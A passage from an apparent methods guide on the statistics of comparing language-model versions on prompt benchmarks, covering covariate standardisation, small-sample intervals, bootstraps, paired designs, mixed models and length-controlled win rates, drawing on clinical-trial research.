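The software eventually stops and reports a prediction of almost exactly 100% for those twelve prompts. That may be a reasonable estimate of the success rate, but the prediction errors are practically zero, so the variance formula gives almost no uncertainty for those prompts. Yet a version with a true success rate of 90% would solve all twelve 28% of the time.

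*Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* measures how often separation occurs in simulated trials of 30 to 150 patients with two yes-or-no features. With 30 or 60 patients and strong features, it occurred in up to 30% of trials or slightly more. It never occurred with more than 90 patients. R's standard fitting routine reported a failure in only 0.0036% of all trials, so an evaluator can't rely on an error message to detect separation. The R package detectseparation tests for it directly.

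Separation caused by features did little harm to the standardised difference in these simulations. Separation is a serious problem when a version succeeds, or fails, on every prompt it gets. Removing features doesn't help then, because the version itself predicts the result.

The usual remedy is Firth correction, which adds a penalty to the likelihood that keeps every coefficient finite. It also pulls predictions towards 50%. If a version solves five of five prompts of some kind, and the model has a separate coefficient for that kind, Firth correction predicts a success rate of 5.5/6, or 92%, instead of 100%. The prediction errors then no longer sum to zero within each version. More precisely, the predictions on A's own prompts add up to

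(A's successes) + Σ a_i (1/2 − p̂_i)

where a_i is the prompt's leverage, a measure of how strongly its own result affects its own prediction. The leverages over the whole pool add up to the number of coefficients, so each extra feature can increase the distortion.

Zhang, Liu and Chu (2025), in *Bias reduction in g-computation for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials*, tested Firth correction in simulated trials of 60 to 180 patients, with success rates of 25% and 60% and up to ten features. The correction improved the coverage of the interval for the difference, but it shrank the estimated difference towards zero, especially with few patients and many features. They show that this bias remains in small samples even when the model is correct, whereas the main small-sample bias of an ordinary logistic fit vanishes in that case.

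Their solution keeps the actual results on the prompts that a version answered and predicts only the missing ones, using Firth coefficients with the penalty's effect subtracted. For differences, they recommend the simplest form of this estimator when the sample is small or separation occurs, and an ordinary fit otherwise.

They also correct the standard error by multiplying each prediction error by 1 + a_i before computing the variance. This compensates for prediction errors that are too small because the model was fitted to the same results. The adjustment can overcorrect when there are few features, so they advise using it only if simulations give clear evidence that the ordinary interval is too narrow.

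In a subgroup of 48 patients from the opioid trial, an ordinary logistic regression gave the urine test a coefficient of −18.68, which, taken literally, would change the odds by a factor of about 130 million. The new method estimated a difference of 22.7 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 48.9, compared with −3.6 to 51.1 without adjustment. Adjustment reduced the estimated variance by 8%. Firth correction made the regression usable, but 48 patients were too few for a precise estimate, and both intervals were still about 50 points wide.

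### Pools of 150 prompts or fewer

The same simulations of 30 to 150 patients compare ten ways to test for a difference, six of which use standardisation. The success rate without treatment was 20%, and the researchers simulated 50,000 trials for each of 45 scenarios. With 30 patients, the formulas of Ge and of Ye produced the most false positives. By about 120 patients, most methods had false positive rates close to the 5% target.

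Two standardisation methods remained conservative at every trial size. One was Liu and Xi's variance with the HC3 correction, which divides each prediction error by 1 − a_i. Zhang and colleagues' multiplier, 1 + a_i, makes a similar but smaller correction. The other was Firth correction, whose intervals had excellent coverage despite the bias. The paper recommends either method when reliable intervals matter most, though both detected fewer real differences in the smallest trials.

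It also recommends the Suissa–Shuster test for strict control of false positives. This is an exact test on the raw rates, so it doesn't rely on a normal approximation. It was the least likely of the ten to find a real difference because it ignores the prompt features.

All ten methods often missed moderate improvements. When the treatment raised the success rate from 20% to 35%, they detected the difference in about 10% of trials with 30 patients and about 60% with 150. For a team comparing two versions on 30 prompts, the small sample is a bigger problem than the choice of formula.

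In a 2025 position paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova show that error bars of ±1.96 standard errors, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), are usually much too narrow on small, specialised language-model benchmarks. They accept these error bars for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but recommend simple Bayesian and frequentist alternatives for small ones.

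In the extreme case, where a model solves 30 of 30 problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 89% to 100%.

These alternatives were designed for raw rates. No equally simple interval exists for a standardised rate, and the robust formulas above rely on the normal approximation. The position paper therefore favours raw rates with a Wilson or Bayesian interval when a pool has only a few dozen prompts. Simulations by Ye and colleagues show that the normal approximation can work well for the standardised difference with 200 or more prompts, provided that successes and failures are both common and there are few features.

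### More features than the pool can support

Evaluators can easily collect dozens of features for each prompt, such as topic tags, length, language and the results of several older models. *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026) tested trials with many features relative to the number of patients. The next table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for a difference in success rates with 200 patients, from 1,000 simulated trials per row. The outcome models were logistic regressions with a weak prior to keep the coefficients finite, then recalibrated as described below.

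| Features | Standard method | Five-part cross-fitting | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 84.3% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| 80 | 59.6% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| 140 | 25.0% | 94.1% | 94.0% |

The standard error is a bigger problem than the estimate. With 40 features, the standard method's estimate was off by only 0.3 points on average, but its standard error averaged 0.047 when the true spread of the estimates was 0.062. The estimate was substantially biased only in the most extreme case, with 140 features, where it understated a true difference of about 10.5 points by 4.3 points.

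A traditional correction multiplies the variance by (n − 1) / (n − p − 1), where p is the number of features. With 200 prompts and 40 features, this would raise a standard error of 0.047 to 0.053, well short of 0.062. Alene and colleagues note that the factor has no formal justification outside ordinary linear regression. Using the lasso, a method that drops weak features, was not enough either, since with 40 features it raised coverage only from 84.3% to 85.8%.

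Cross-fitting worked well with 200 patients but less well with 50 patients and five features, where its coverage was 88.6%, about the same as the standard method's. Alene and colleagues suspect that the recalibration step is unreliable in such small samples.

That step is useful in its own right for an evaluator who has used Firth correction or another penalty. It fits a second logistic regression that only adds one constant per version to the first regression's log odds. The constants shift the predictions until their average for each version matches that version's raw rate on its own prompts. The errors then sum to zero again, which restores the standardised rate's protection against a wrong regression model.

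Alene and colleagues got the best results from methods that leave out one patient at a time. One of these fits a linear regression for each treatment and subtracts each patient's contribution to their own prediction. In the simulations with 200 patients, its coverage stayed between 93% and 96%, even with 140 features and even though a linear model is wrong for success-or-failure outcomes.

Cross-fitting made the error bar valid, but it couldn't recover the precision lost to estimating so many coefficients. In the scenario with ten features, the cross-fitted difference had a true spread of 0.059, compared with 0.068 for the raw difference. With 40 features its spread was 0.065, and with 140 it was noisier than the raw difference.

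The same pattern appeared in a real trial of a sleep apnoea treatment, with 124 patients and a yes-or-no measure of high blood pressure. The standard 95% interval was 22 points wide with 6 features, 11 points with 50 and 10 points with 67. The interval from cross-fitting combined with the lasso widened from 24 to 29 and then 30 points, while the unadjusted interval was 32 points wide throughout. The standard interval included zero with 6 features but excluded it with 67. An evaluator whose error bar halves after adding dozens of weak features therefore has reason to suspect overfitting.

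A rough rule from these results is to use Ye's formula with at most one feature for every twenty prompts, a ratio that lowered coverage by about a percentage point with 200 patients. The rule also requires enough successes and failures. In the simulations with rare events, six features for 250 patients were well within the limit, but the false positive rate was more than twice the target. A topic with ten categories counts as nine features because the regression needs nine coefficients for it.

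### What to resample in a bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by repeating the analysis on datasets resampled from the real one. It needs no variance formula, but the evaluator has to choose what to resample, and that choice determines which variance the bootstrap estimates.

To get the population variance, as Steingrimsson and colleagues do, the evaluator draws n prompts from the pool with replacement, keeping each prompt's features, version and result together. The evaluator then refits the outcome model and averages its predictions over the new set of prompts. The evaluator repeats this a thousand or more times, and the standard deviation of the resulting rates is the standard error. In the 400-prompt example, version A's standard error is about 3.1 points.

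Another kind of bootstrap keeps the features fixed and resamples only the residuals, the differences between results and predictions. For success-or-failure outcomes, the equivalent is to simulate new results from the predicted chances of success. Every artificial pool then has exactly 200 easy and 200 hard prompts, so the standard error is only about 2.7 points. This reflects the feature-fixed variance, and more repetitions won't make it reflect the population variance.

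If the code resamples whole prompts and refits the model but mistakenly averages the predictions over the original pool, the mix of prompts never changes, and the standard error is again about 2.7 points. Fitting the model only once, on the original data, is also wrong because it leaves out the uncertainty in the coefficients.

The bootstrap did well in the simulations with rare events, but partly because its standard errors were too large. With 50 patients and no treatment effect, its standard error averaged 0.129, against a true value of 0.116. It was less reliable in the comparison of ten methods, where it produced too many false positives with 30 patients, though fewer than Ye's formula.

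Resampling is also a problem when failures are rare. If version B has three failures in a pool of 250, about 5% of resamples will contain none of them. The regression then has no finite coefficients, and many programs will fail or print a warning. Discarding those resamples would make the standard error wrong, because they are the ones in which B looked best. Adding a small penalty to the regression and then applying the recalibration step would allow them to be kept. The leave-one-out formula is simpler for such a pool because it needs no resampling.

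### Testing the interval on old results

All these simulations used invented patients or a few real trials, not prompts. A team can run a more relevant test if it has an old evaluation in which two versions answered the same few thousand prompts. It treats those prompts as the population, so it knows the true difference between the versions. It then draws a pool of the planned size with replacement, randomly assigns each prompt to one version, hides the other version's result and computes the interval exactly as planned.

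After 2,000 repetitions, the share of intervals that contain the true difference estimates the coverage to within about one percentage point. If the share is 90%, the team can drop features or switch to the leave-one-out formula and rerun the test. The team should choose a method before it sees any results from the new versions.

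## What do prompt features add when both versions answer every prompt?

When both versions answer every prompt, adjusting for prompt features doesn't change either version's success rate or the difference between the two rates. Suppose A and B each attempt the same 200 easy prompts and 200 hard ones. A solves 180 easy prompts and 60 hard ones, while B solves 180 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, so their raw rates are 60% and 70%. A logistic regression with difficulty as its feature gives standardised rates of exactly 60% and 70%, and so does a regression with ten more features or with none.

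This follows from the error equations for canonical links, which make A's prediction errors sum to zero over the prompts that A answered. In a crossed design those prompts are the whole pool, and therefore

(1/n) Σ h(X_i, A, β̂) = (1/n) Σ Y_i^A

This equality holds in every dataset, even if the pool is small or the regression is wrong. The single regression without an interaction predicts 87.3% for A on easy prompts and 32.7% on hard ones, and the average is still exactly 60%.

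A random forest or a probit model has no such equation, but the augmented estimator gives the same result. When A has answered the whole pool, the predictions in the estimator's two terms cancel, leaving the raw rate. An evaluator with complete results from a crossed design can therefore report raw rates and use the outcome model only for other purposes, such as describing how success varies with prompt length.

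### The feature-fixed interval gets worse

Using the features can still make the error bar too small. A's raw rate over 400 randomly sampled prompts has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 0.0245. An evaluator who fits the regression anyway and uses the feature-fixed standard error gets √(0.15 / 400), or 0.0194, where 0.15 is the average variance of A's results among prompts of the same difficulty. A 95% interval based on this smaller standard error contains the population rate only about 88% of the time, compared with 91% in the split design.

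Coverage falls because A now has twice as many results. That halves the variance from the coefficients, but the variance from the mix of easy and hard prompts stays the same because the pool still has 400 prompts. The feature-fixed formula omits the variance from the prompt mix, whose share of the total grows from 23% to 37.5%. If the features explain 75% of the variation in results, using them with this formula would leave the estimate unchanged but make its interval half as wide as it should be. The interval would then cover the population rate about 67% of the time, compared with 78% in a split design.

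### Balancing the features in a split design

A split design can get part of the same benefit if the evaluator balances the assignment by difficulty. If the pool has 200 easy prompts and 200 hard ones, the evaluator randomly assigns 100 from each group to each version. Trial statisticians call this stratified randomisation. It is easier with prompts than with patients, because patients join a trial one at a time, whereas an evaluator usually has the whole pool before the first run.

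As Bartlett explains, standardisation then has nothing left to correct. A's average prediction on its own prompts equals its raw rate. B's prompts have the same mix of easy and hard, so A's average prediction is the same on them and over the whole pool. Bartlett's second simulation repeated the four medical-event scenarios described earlier, but balanced the assignment on the single patient feature.

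| | Correct model | Wrong distribution | Wrong averages, negative binomial | Wrong averages, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the raw average divided by that of the standardised one | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Coverage, usual interval for the raw average | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Coverage, feature-fixed interval | 89.5% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| Coverage, corrected interval | 94.2% | 94.4% | 88.7% | 95.2% |

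Without balancing, the raw average had 28% more variance than the standardised average in the first scenario. With balancing, it had 2% more in that scenario, and in the third scenario the standardised average had more variance than the raw average and was also biased. The augmented estimator had the same variance as the raw average in all four scenarios.

The usual interval for the raw average was slightly too wide because its formula treats the number of easy prompts each version gets as random. In the 400-prompt example, it gives A a standard error of 0.0346, as if A's 200 prompts were an ordinary random sample. Their mix matches that of all 400, so the true standard error is 0.0312, and the usual interval would cover the population rate about 97% of the time. *Model-Robust Inference for Clinical Trials that Improve Precision by Stratified Randomization* (2019) gives a formula for survival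 curves that removes this kind of excess by subtracting the variation between the balanced groups.

The simplest remedy for an evaluator is to standardise anyway and use the population standard error. The rate will hardly change, but the interval will have about the right width. Features that the assignment did not balance can still improve the estimate. Bartlett's intervals for the augmented estimator covered the true value in 94.1% to 94.9% of the balanced trials, even with the wrong outcome model, although Bartlett could not fully explain why they did so well.

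### The paired standard error

Balancing equalises only what the evaluator has recorded. In a crossed design, the two versions face the same hidden traps too, and the error bar for their difference should reflect this. Miller recommends computing it from the difference on each prompt, d_i = Y_i^B − Y_i^A:

SE = √{Σ (d_i − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n}

Here d̄ is the average difference. For success-or-failure results, d_i is 1 if only B solved the prompt, −1 if only A did, and 0 if they had the same result. If q_A is the share of prompts that only A solved and q_B the share that only B solved, Wang writes the variance of d_i using only these two disagreement rates, as q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)².

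Suppose B alone solves 88 of the 400 prompts and A alone solves 48, as we would expect if the two versions' results were independent among prompts of the same difficulty. B leads by 40 prompts, or ten percentage points, and the variance of the per-prompt difference is 0.12 + 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.33. The paired standard error is √(0.33 / 400), or 0.0287. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts would give a standard error of 0.0335.

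Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) / n, where x_A and x_B are the versions' chances of success on the same prompt. Random variation between runs doesn't contribute to this covariance because it is independent for A and B, so the gain comes entirely from the same prompts being hard for both versions. If the two versions' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator can measure them exactly, pairing removes a third of the variance.

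Fitting the outcome model does not reliably give the paired standard error, because regression software treats the 800 results as independent rows. In the example, the software gives the difference a feature-fixed standard error of 0.0283, close to the correct 0.0287. But if the versions also share hidden traps, the correct value is lower and the software's output doesn't change. Readers can't calculate the paired standard error from two published error bars either, because they also need the correlation between the scores. Wang points out that a leaderboard with one error bar per model can therefore mislead, because two similar models may be much easier to tell apart than either is from a very different baseline with the same score.

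Medicine's closest equivalent is the crossover trial, in which each patient gets both treatments in random order. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) shows that, in a simple case, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many patients as a trial that gives each patient one treatment, where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two results. Each patient in a crossover trial provides two results, so it needs 1 − ρ times as many measurements.

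Covariates can still improve a crossover trial because the order of treatment matters. Patients may change between the two periods, and by chance the patients assigned to one order may change more than those assigned to the other. Adjustment corrects for this imbalance if the covariates predict the change, though Shi and Ye expect the benefit to be small or modest in most trials. A model that starts each prompt afresh has no order effects, so adjustment doesn't provide even this benefit.

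*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning makes a model more self-interested or more willing to carry out harmful requests. It uses a paired design, in which the model answers the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from a single unchanged model and, as expected, finds no difference. Evaluators can run the same check with little extra work, and it would reveal an error bar that leaves out the variation between runs.

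### Two ways to spend 400 runs

A crossed design on 400 prompts takes 800 runs. A fair comparison with the split design uses the same number of runs for each design. With 400 runs, the two versions can either split 400 prompts between them or both answer the same 200.

The table gives the standard errors for the running example. In the first three columns of numbers, the versions' results are independent among prompts of the same difficulty. In the last column, half the prompts of each difficulty contain a hidden trap. The trap lowers both versions' chances of success from 100% to 80% on easy prompts. On hard prompts, it lowers A's chance from 60% to 0% and B's from 80% to 20%.

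| Use of 400 runs | Rate of A | Rate of B | Difference | Difference with hidden traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 400 prompts, raw rates | 0.0346 | 0.0324 | 0.0474 | 0.0474 |
| Split 400 prompts, standardised rates | 0.0312 | 0.0308 | 0.0403 | 0.0403 |
| Both answer the same 200, raw rates | 0.0346 | 0.0324 | 0.0406 | 0.0339 |
| Both answer 200 of 400, standardised over all 400 | 0.0312 | 0.0308 | 0.0403 | 0.0335 |

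Without hidden traps, splitting and standardising is very slightly better than pairing for estimating the difference (0.0403 against 0.0406). It is clearly better for estimating the separate rates, because the population's mix of easy and hard prompts can be estimated more precisely from 400 prompts than from 200. If difficulty is the only thing that affects both versions' results, recording it is as good as pairing.

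The traps reverse this because both versions now tend to fail on the same prompts, for a reason that nobody recorded. They disagree on 48 of 200 prompts instead of 68. Pairing removes the shared variation and lowers the standard error of the difference to 0.0339. The split design can't remove it, since it runs only one version on each trap, and would need about 565 runs to match the precision that pairing achieves with 400.

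Very little hidden agreement is enough for pairing to estimate the difference more precisely. With equal budgets, this happens whenever 4c > G, where c is the average covariance between the versions' results among prompts with the same features, and G is the variance of the predicted gap between the versions, Var{h(X, B) − h(X, A)}. In the example, G is 0.01, so c only has to exceed 0.0025, which corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.02 between the versions' results on prompts of equal difficulty.

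The last row of the table is the best choice in most offline evaluations. Both versions answer a random 200 of the 400 prompts, and the evaluator fits the outcome model to those results and averages its predictions over all 400. The features matter again here because A's prediction errors cancel over the 200 answered prompts, but the average covers the whole pool. If the model is correct, the squared standard error of the difference is the variance of the per-prompt difference between B's and A's prediction errors, divided by 200, plus G divided by 400.

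A team with enough prompts for a split design can nearly always use a paired design instead, where both versions answer each prompt, for the same money. The main exception is live traffic. Pairing can also be the worse choice if the versions have opposite strengths. In the earlier example of coding and translation prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.0574 when pairing on 200 prompts, compared with 0.0490 for the split.

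### How much difficulty do real models share?

Suppose two versions have equally variable results and B leads by the same number of points whatever the features. In a split design, the variance of the difference is then proportional to 1 − R², where R² is the share of variation that the features explain. In a paired design with the same number of runs, it is proportional to 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the versions' results on the same prompt. The split design is therefore as precise as the paired design only if R² is at least r.

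Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's results when its accuracy is p. For two models with similar accuracy, this implies that r is about 0.5. Features such as subject and length would then have to explain about half of the variation in results to match pairing. The difficulty label in the example explains less than that (37.5% for A).

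When models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test, Wang finds that their results are closer to independent, so pairing reduces the standard error of a difference less. On HumanEval, pairing typically reduces it from 6 points to 4, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to 1 or 2 points.

Human difficulty ratings can be poor substitutes for shared difficulty. In an analysis of 22 frontier models, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty ratings for the GPQA-Diamond science questions and their difficulty for the models, so standardising on those ratings would probably have gained little. Subject carried some information, since chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions.

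Much of the noise that remains after pairing the results comes from the runs. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging the answers from five consecutive checkpoints.

Repeated answers usually improve precision less than new prompts do. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions, and the smallest difference the evaluator can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Collecting ten answers per question reduces it to 7.5 points. By the same formula, using those runs on 1,980 different questions would reduce it to about 4.2 points. Repeats make sense when the team has run out of prompts, or when the two versions are so similar that nearly all the noise comes from variation between repeated runs.

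### Prompt identity as a random effect

Mixed models offer another way to use shared difficulty. Instead of describing a prompt by its features, a mixed model gives each prompt its own difficulty, called a random effect. A simple version for success-or-failure results is

log{p_i^z / (1 − p_i^z)} = α_z + u_i

where α_z is the ability of version z and u_i is how easy prompt i is. The software doesn't estimate each u_i freely. It assumes that they come from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates how widely they spread.

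As with an ordinary logistic regression, α_z is not itself a success rate. To get the population rate, the evaluator has to average the predictions over the whole distribution of u_i. This is standardisation again, with an assumed distribution in place of the observed features. If α_z is 1 and the u_i have a standard deviation of 2, the version solves a prompt of average difficulty 73% of the time, but its population rate is about 65%.

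Keller and colleagues tested such models on results from GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's plot for GPQA-Diamond shows similar estimates of the population rate from every method. The intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower for averages over repeated runs, and narrowest for the mixed model. The simple average's intervals were still valid, so the mixed model's advantage was precision.

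The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple model above assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, and that a prompt which is harder for one version is harder for the other by the same amount. If both assumptions are true, they give the evaluator information about prompts outside the pool that isn't in the raw results. If either is false, both the estimate and its interval may be wrong, and random assignment doesn't prevent this because the error doesn't come from how the prompts were divided.

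NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. For example, they can look for a group of prompts that no model ever solves, which Wang also found in real benchmarks. A normal distribution fits such a group badly because it gives every prompt some chance of success. These prompts may go unsolved because their answer keys are wrong.

For two versions and one run per prompt, a mixed model can reproduce the paired analysis. Mandujano Reyes (2026) shows this in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* for a linear model of the scores with an effect for each question. The linear model's test of whether two language models differ is equivalent to Miller's paired test. A linear model only approximates success-or-failure scores, so Mandujano Reyes recommends checking the result with a rank-based test or a logistic mixed model.

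Mandujano Reyes also shows what happens when the question effect is missing. Six open models of about seven billion parameters answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference between two models |
|---|---|
| Mixed model with a subject effect only | 0.0157 |
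| Mixed model with subject and question effects | 0.0130 |
| Paired test | 0.0128 |

An unpaired comparison would give about 0.016, so the subject effect alone barely improved precision. Adding the question effect recovered the gain from pairing. Without the question effect, the evaluator would need about 46% more questions for the same precision. The difficulty shared by these models varied mostly between questions within a subject, which a subject label can't capture.

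The omission is easy to miss because the software fits the smaller model without a warning. Mandujano Reyes's own first attempt included only the subject effect. In a separate simulation, the software estimated the random-effect variances as zero, which silently turned the mixed model into an ordinary regression. An evaluator who uses a mixed model to compare two versions should therefore also compute the paired standard error. If the mixed model's standard error is much larger, the model has probably failed to account for the pairing. If it is much smaller, the difference comes from the model's assumptions.

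Mixed models are more useful when there are many language models or repeated runs. NIST used them to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. They were more consistent on the same question in the table task, and the table questions also differed more from one another. Pairing should therefore help more on the table task, and repeated runs should help more on the fallacy task.

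## Which prompt features may be used, and how much precision do they buy?

A prompt feature is safe to use only if neither version can change it. A prompt's subject, its length and an older model's result on it all qualify. This rules out response length, the number of tool calls and run time, which depend on the version that answers. An evaluator may run the older model after the experiment, since neither version affects its result, even though the rule is usually stated as "fixed before the version answers".

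The rule comes from the consistency proof, which requires the prompts assigned to A to have the same distribution of features as the whole pool. Random assignment ensures this only for features that don't depend on the assignment.

Suppose two versions of a coding agent, A and B, each attempt half of a large pool of prompts. Both succeed in 80% of the runs where they test their code and in 40% of the others. B improves on A only by testing its code more often.

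| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which the agent tests its code | 25% | 75% |
| True success rate | 50% | 70% |
| Standardised rate with testing as a feature | 60% | 60% |

The agents test their code in half of all runs, so the outcome model predicts an average of 60% for both versions. B's 20-point lead disappears because all of it came from testing. A larger pool or a separate regression for each version would give the same wrong answer.

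A forbidden feature can also make one version look better when the two are equally good. Suppose versions A and B both solve 90% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones, and half the prompts are hard. A makes 5 tool calls on an easy prompt and 10 on a hard one, while B makes 10 and 20. If the number of calls is the feature, separate logistic regressions give standardised rates of 38% for A and 77% for B, although both true rates are 60%. Among runs with 10 calls, the regressions compare A's hard prompts with B's easy ones.

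In live traffic, a conversation's topic is a safe feature if the label comes from the customer's first message, but not if it comes from the full transcript, which includes the version's replies and the customer's reactions to them. Tool calls and run time are better treated as outcomes, each with its own standardised average for each version.

### Holding response length equal

AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used chat benchmark, deliberately breaks the rule to estimate something other than a success rate. For each of its 805 instructions, a judge model compares the evaluated model's response with a baseline model's. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's response. The judge tends to favour longer responses, so developers can raise a model's score by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore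 estimates what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length.

They fit a logistic regression for the chance that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

log odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(L) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x

The θ terms describe the two models. L is the difference in response length divided by its standard deviation, and the tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. The last term allows for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of a win over all 805 instructions, with L set to zero for each.

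This is standardisation, except that length is set to a fixed value. Difficulty keeps its actual value for each instruction, and Dubois and colleagues include it as an ordinary feature that can improve precision. Length is a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the result partly through length. Fixing it estimates a "controlled direct effect", the part of a model's advantage that doesn't come from length. If the lengths kept their actual values, the average would be close to the raw win rate, because every model answers every instruction.

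Adjusting for length makes the score much harder to inflate. When Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. With the adjustment, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement had a p-value of 0.07 in a bootstrap test. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, still reports the length-controlled rate next to the raw one.

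The length-controlled rate depends heavily on the regression, since no one randomised the lengths. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

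*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs both long and short responses from every model, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. The paper warns that the rate may be inaccurate for one of its own models, whose responses had grown by 1,883 characters on average. The rate can also still be gamed somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length.

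It is also debatable whether an evaluator should remove the effect of length at all. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the higher win rates of longer responses to the extra information they contain. If users want that information, length control removes credit for part of what makes a response good. The adjusted rate is useful for detecting padding, but a team deciding what to release also needs the raw rate, because users will get responses at the length the version writes.

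### Choosing features before seeing the results

Permitted features can still mislead if the evaluator chooses them after seeing the results. Suppose two versions are equally good and difficulty explains 37.5% of the variation in their results. An evaluator who computes both the raw and the standardised difference, and reports whichever is significant, will report a false difference about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Trying more sets of features raises that rate further. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, similarly warns that when nobody measures how much prompt wording and the choice of judge model matter, the effect can resemble p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a significant result.

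A team can choose good features without looking at the new results, either by checking which features predict older models' success on the same prompts or by asking a language model which features should matter. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, had GPT-5.4 pick ten features for each outcome from a set of psychological scales, without using any outcome data. The team should write down the features and the form of the regression before the first run, and keep the list short, because too many features make the error bar too narrow.

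### How much variance a feature removes

In a split design, the gain from a feature follows from the variance formulas in the earlier sections. Write p for the share of prompts that go to version A (called π_A before), and h_A for the predictions h(X, A). If the outcome model is correct, A's results vary partly because the predictions vary and partly because the results scatter around them:

Var(Y^A) = Var(h_A) + Var(Y^A − h_A)

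The two estimates of A's rate then have these variances:

raw rate: Var(h_A) / (np) + Var(Y^A − h_A) / (np)

standardised rate: Var(h_A) / n + Var(Y^A − h_A) / (np)

Only the first terms differ, because the standardised rate estimates the prompt mix from all n prompts. Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by the raw variance gives

share of the variance removed = (1 − p) R²

where R² = Var(h_A) / Var(Y^A) is the share of the variation in A's results that the features explain.

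In the 400-prompt example, R² is 0.09 / 0.24, or 37.5%, for A and 0.04 / 0.21, or 19%, for B. With an even split, standardisation therefore reduces the variance of A's rate by 19% and that of B's rate by about 10%. If a team sends only a tenth of its prompts to a new version, the reduction for that version is 90% of its R². When p is 1, as in a crossed design, the reduction is zero.

For the difference between two versions with an even split, the variances are

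raw: 2 {Var(Y^A) + Var(Y^B)} / n

standardised: 2 {Var(Y^A − h_A) + Var(Y^B − h_B)} / n + Var(h_B − h_A) / n

Subtracting the second from the first leaves {2 Var(h_A) + 2 Var(h_B) − Var(h_B − h_A)} / n, which simplifies to

reduction in variance = Var(h_A + h_B) / n

In the example, the two predictions add up to 1.8 on easy prompts and 0.8 on hard ones, so the variance of their sum is 0.25. Standardisation therefore reduces the variance of the difference by 0.25 / 400 = 0.000625, which is 28% of the raw difference's variance of 0.00225. A team using raw rates would need about 554 prompts for the same precision.

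Standardising improves the precision of the difference more than that of either rate, because the two versions split the same pool of prompts. If A gets extra easy prompts, B gets fewer, so A's raw rate rises, B's falls, and the two errors add up in the difference.

Hammerschmied, Stock and Schnuerch (2026), in *Quantifying and Calibrating Precision Gain From Covariate Adjustment in Clinical Trials*, derive a general formula that covers any split and any smooth comparison of the two rates, including ratios and odds ratios. In the notation used here, the reduction is

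(1/n) Var{√((1 − p)/p) f_A h_A − √(p/(1 − p)) f_B h_B}

where f_A and f_B are the slopes of the comparison with respect to the two rates. For the difference B minus A, they are −1 and 1. The formula gives the most that adjustment for a set of features can achieve in a large sample.

### When good predictors save nothing

Features that predict both versions' results well can still be useless for comparing them, because the reduction in the variance of the difference depends on the sum of the two predictions. In the earlier example, A solves 30% of coding prompts and 90% of translation prompts, and B does the reverse. Subject explains 37.5% of the variation in each version's results and removes 19% of the variance of each rate. But the two predictions add up to 1.2 on every prompt, so subject removes none of the variance of the difference.

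Hammerschmied and colleagues found the same effect in 100,000 simulated trials of 500 patients. A single yes-or-no feature explained 26% of the variation in both treatment groups, but it raised the risk in one group and lowered it in the other. Adjusting for the feature had essentially no effect on the precision of the difference in risk but cut the variance of the risk ratio by 10%. A team should therefore decide whether it will report a difference or a ratio before it estimates how much a feature will help.

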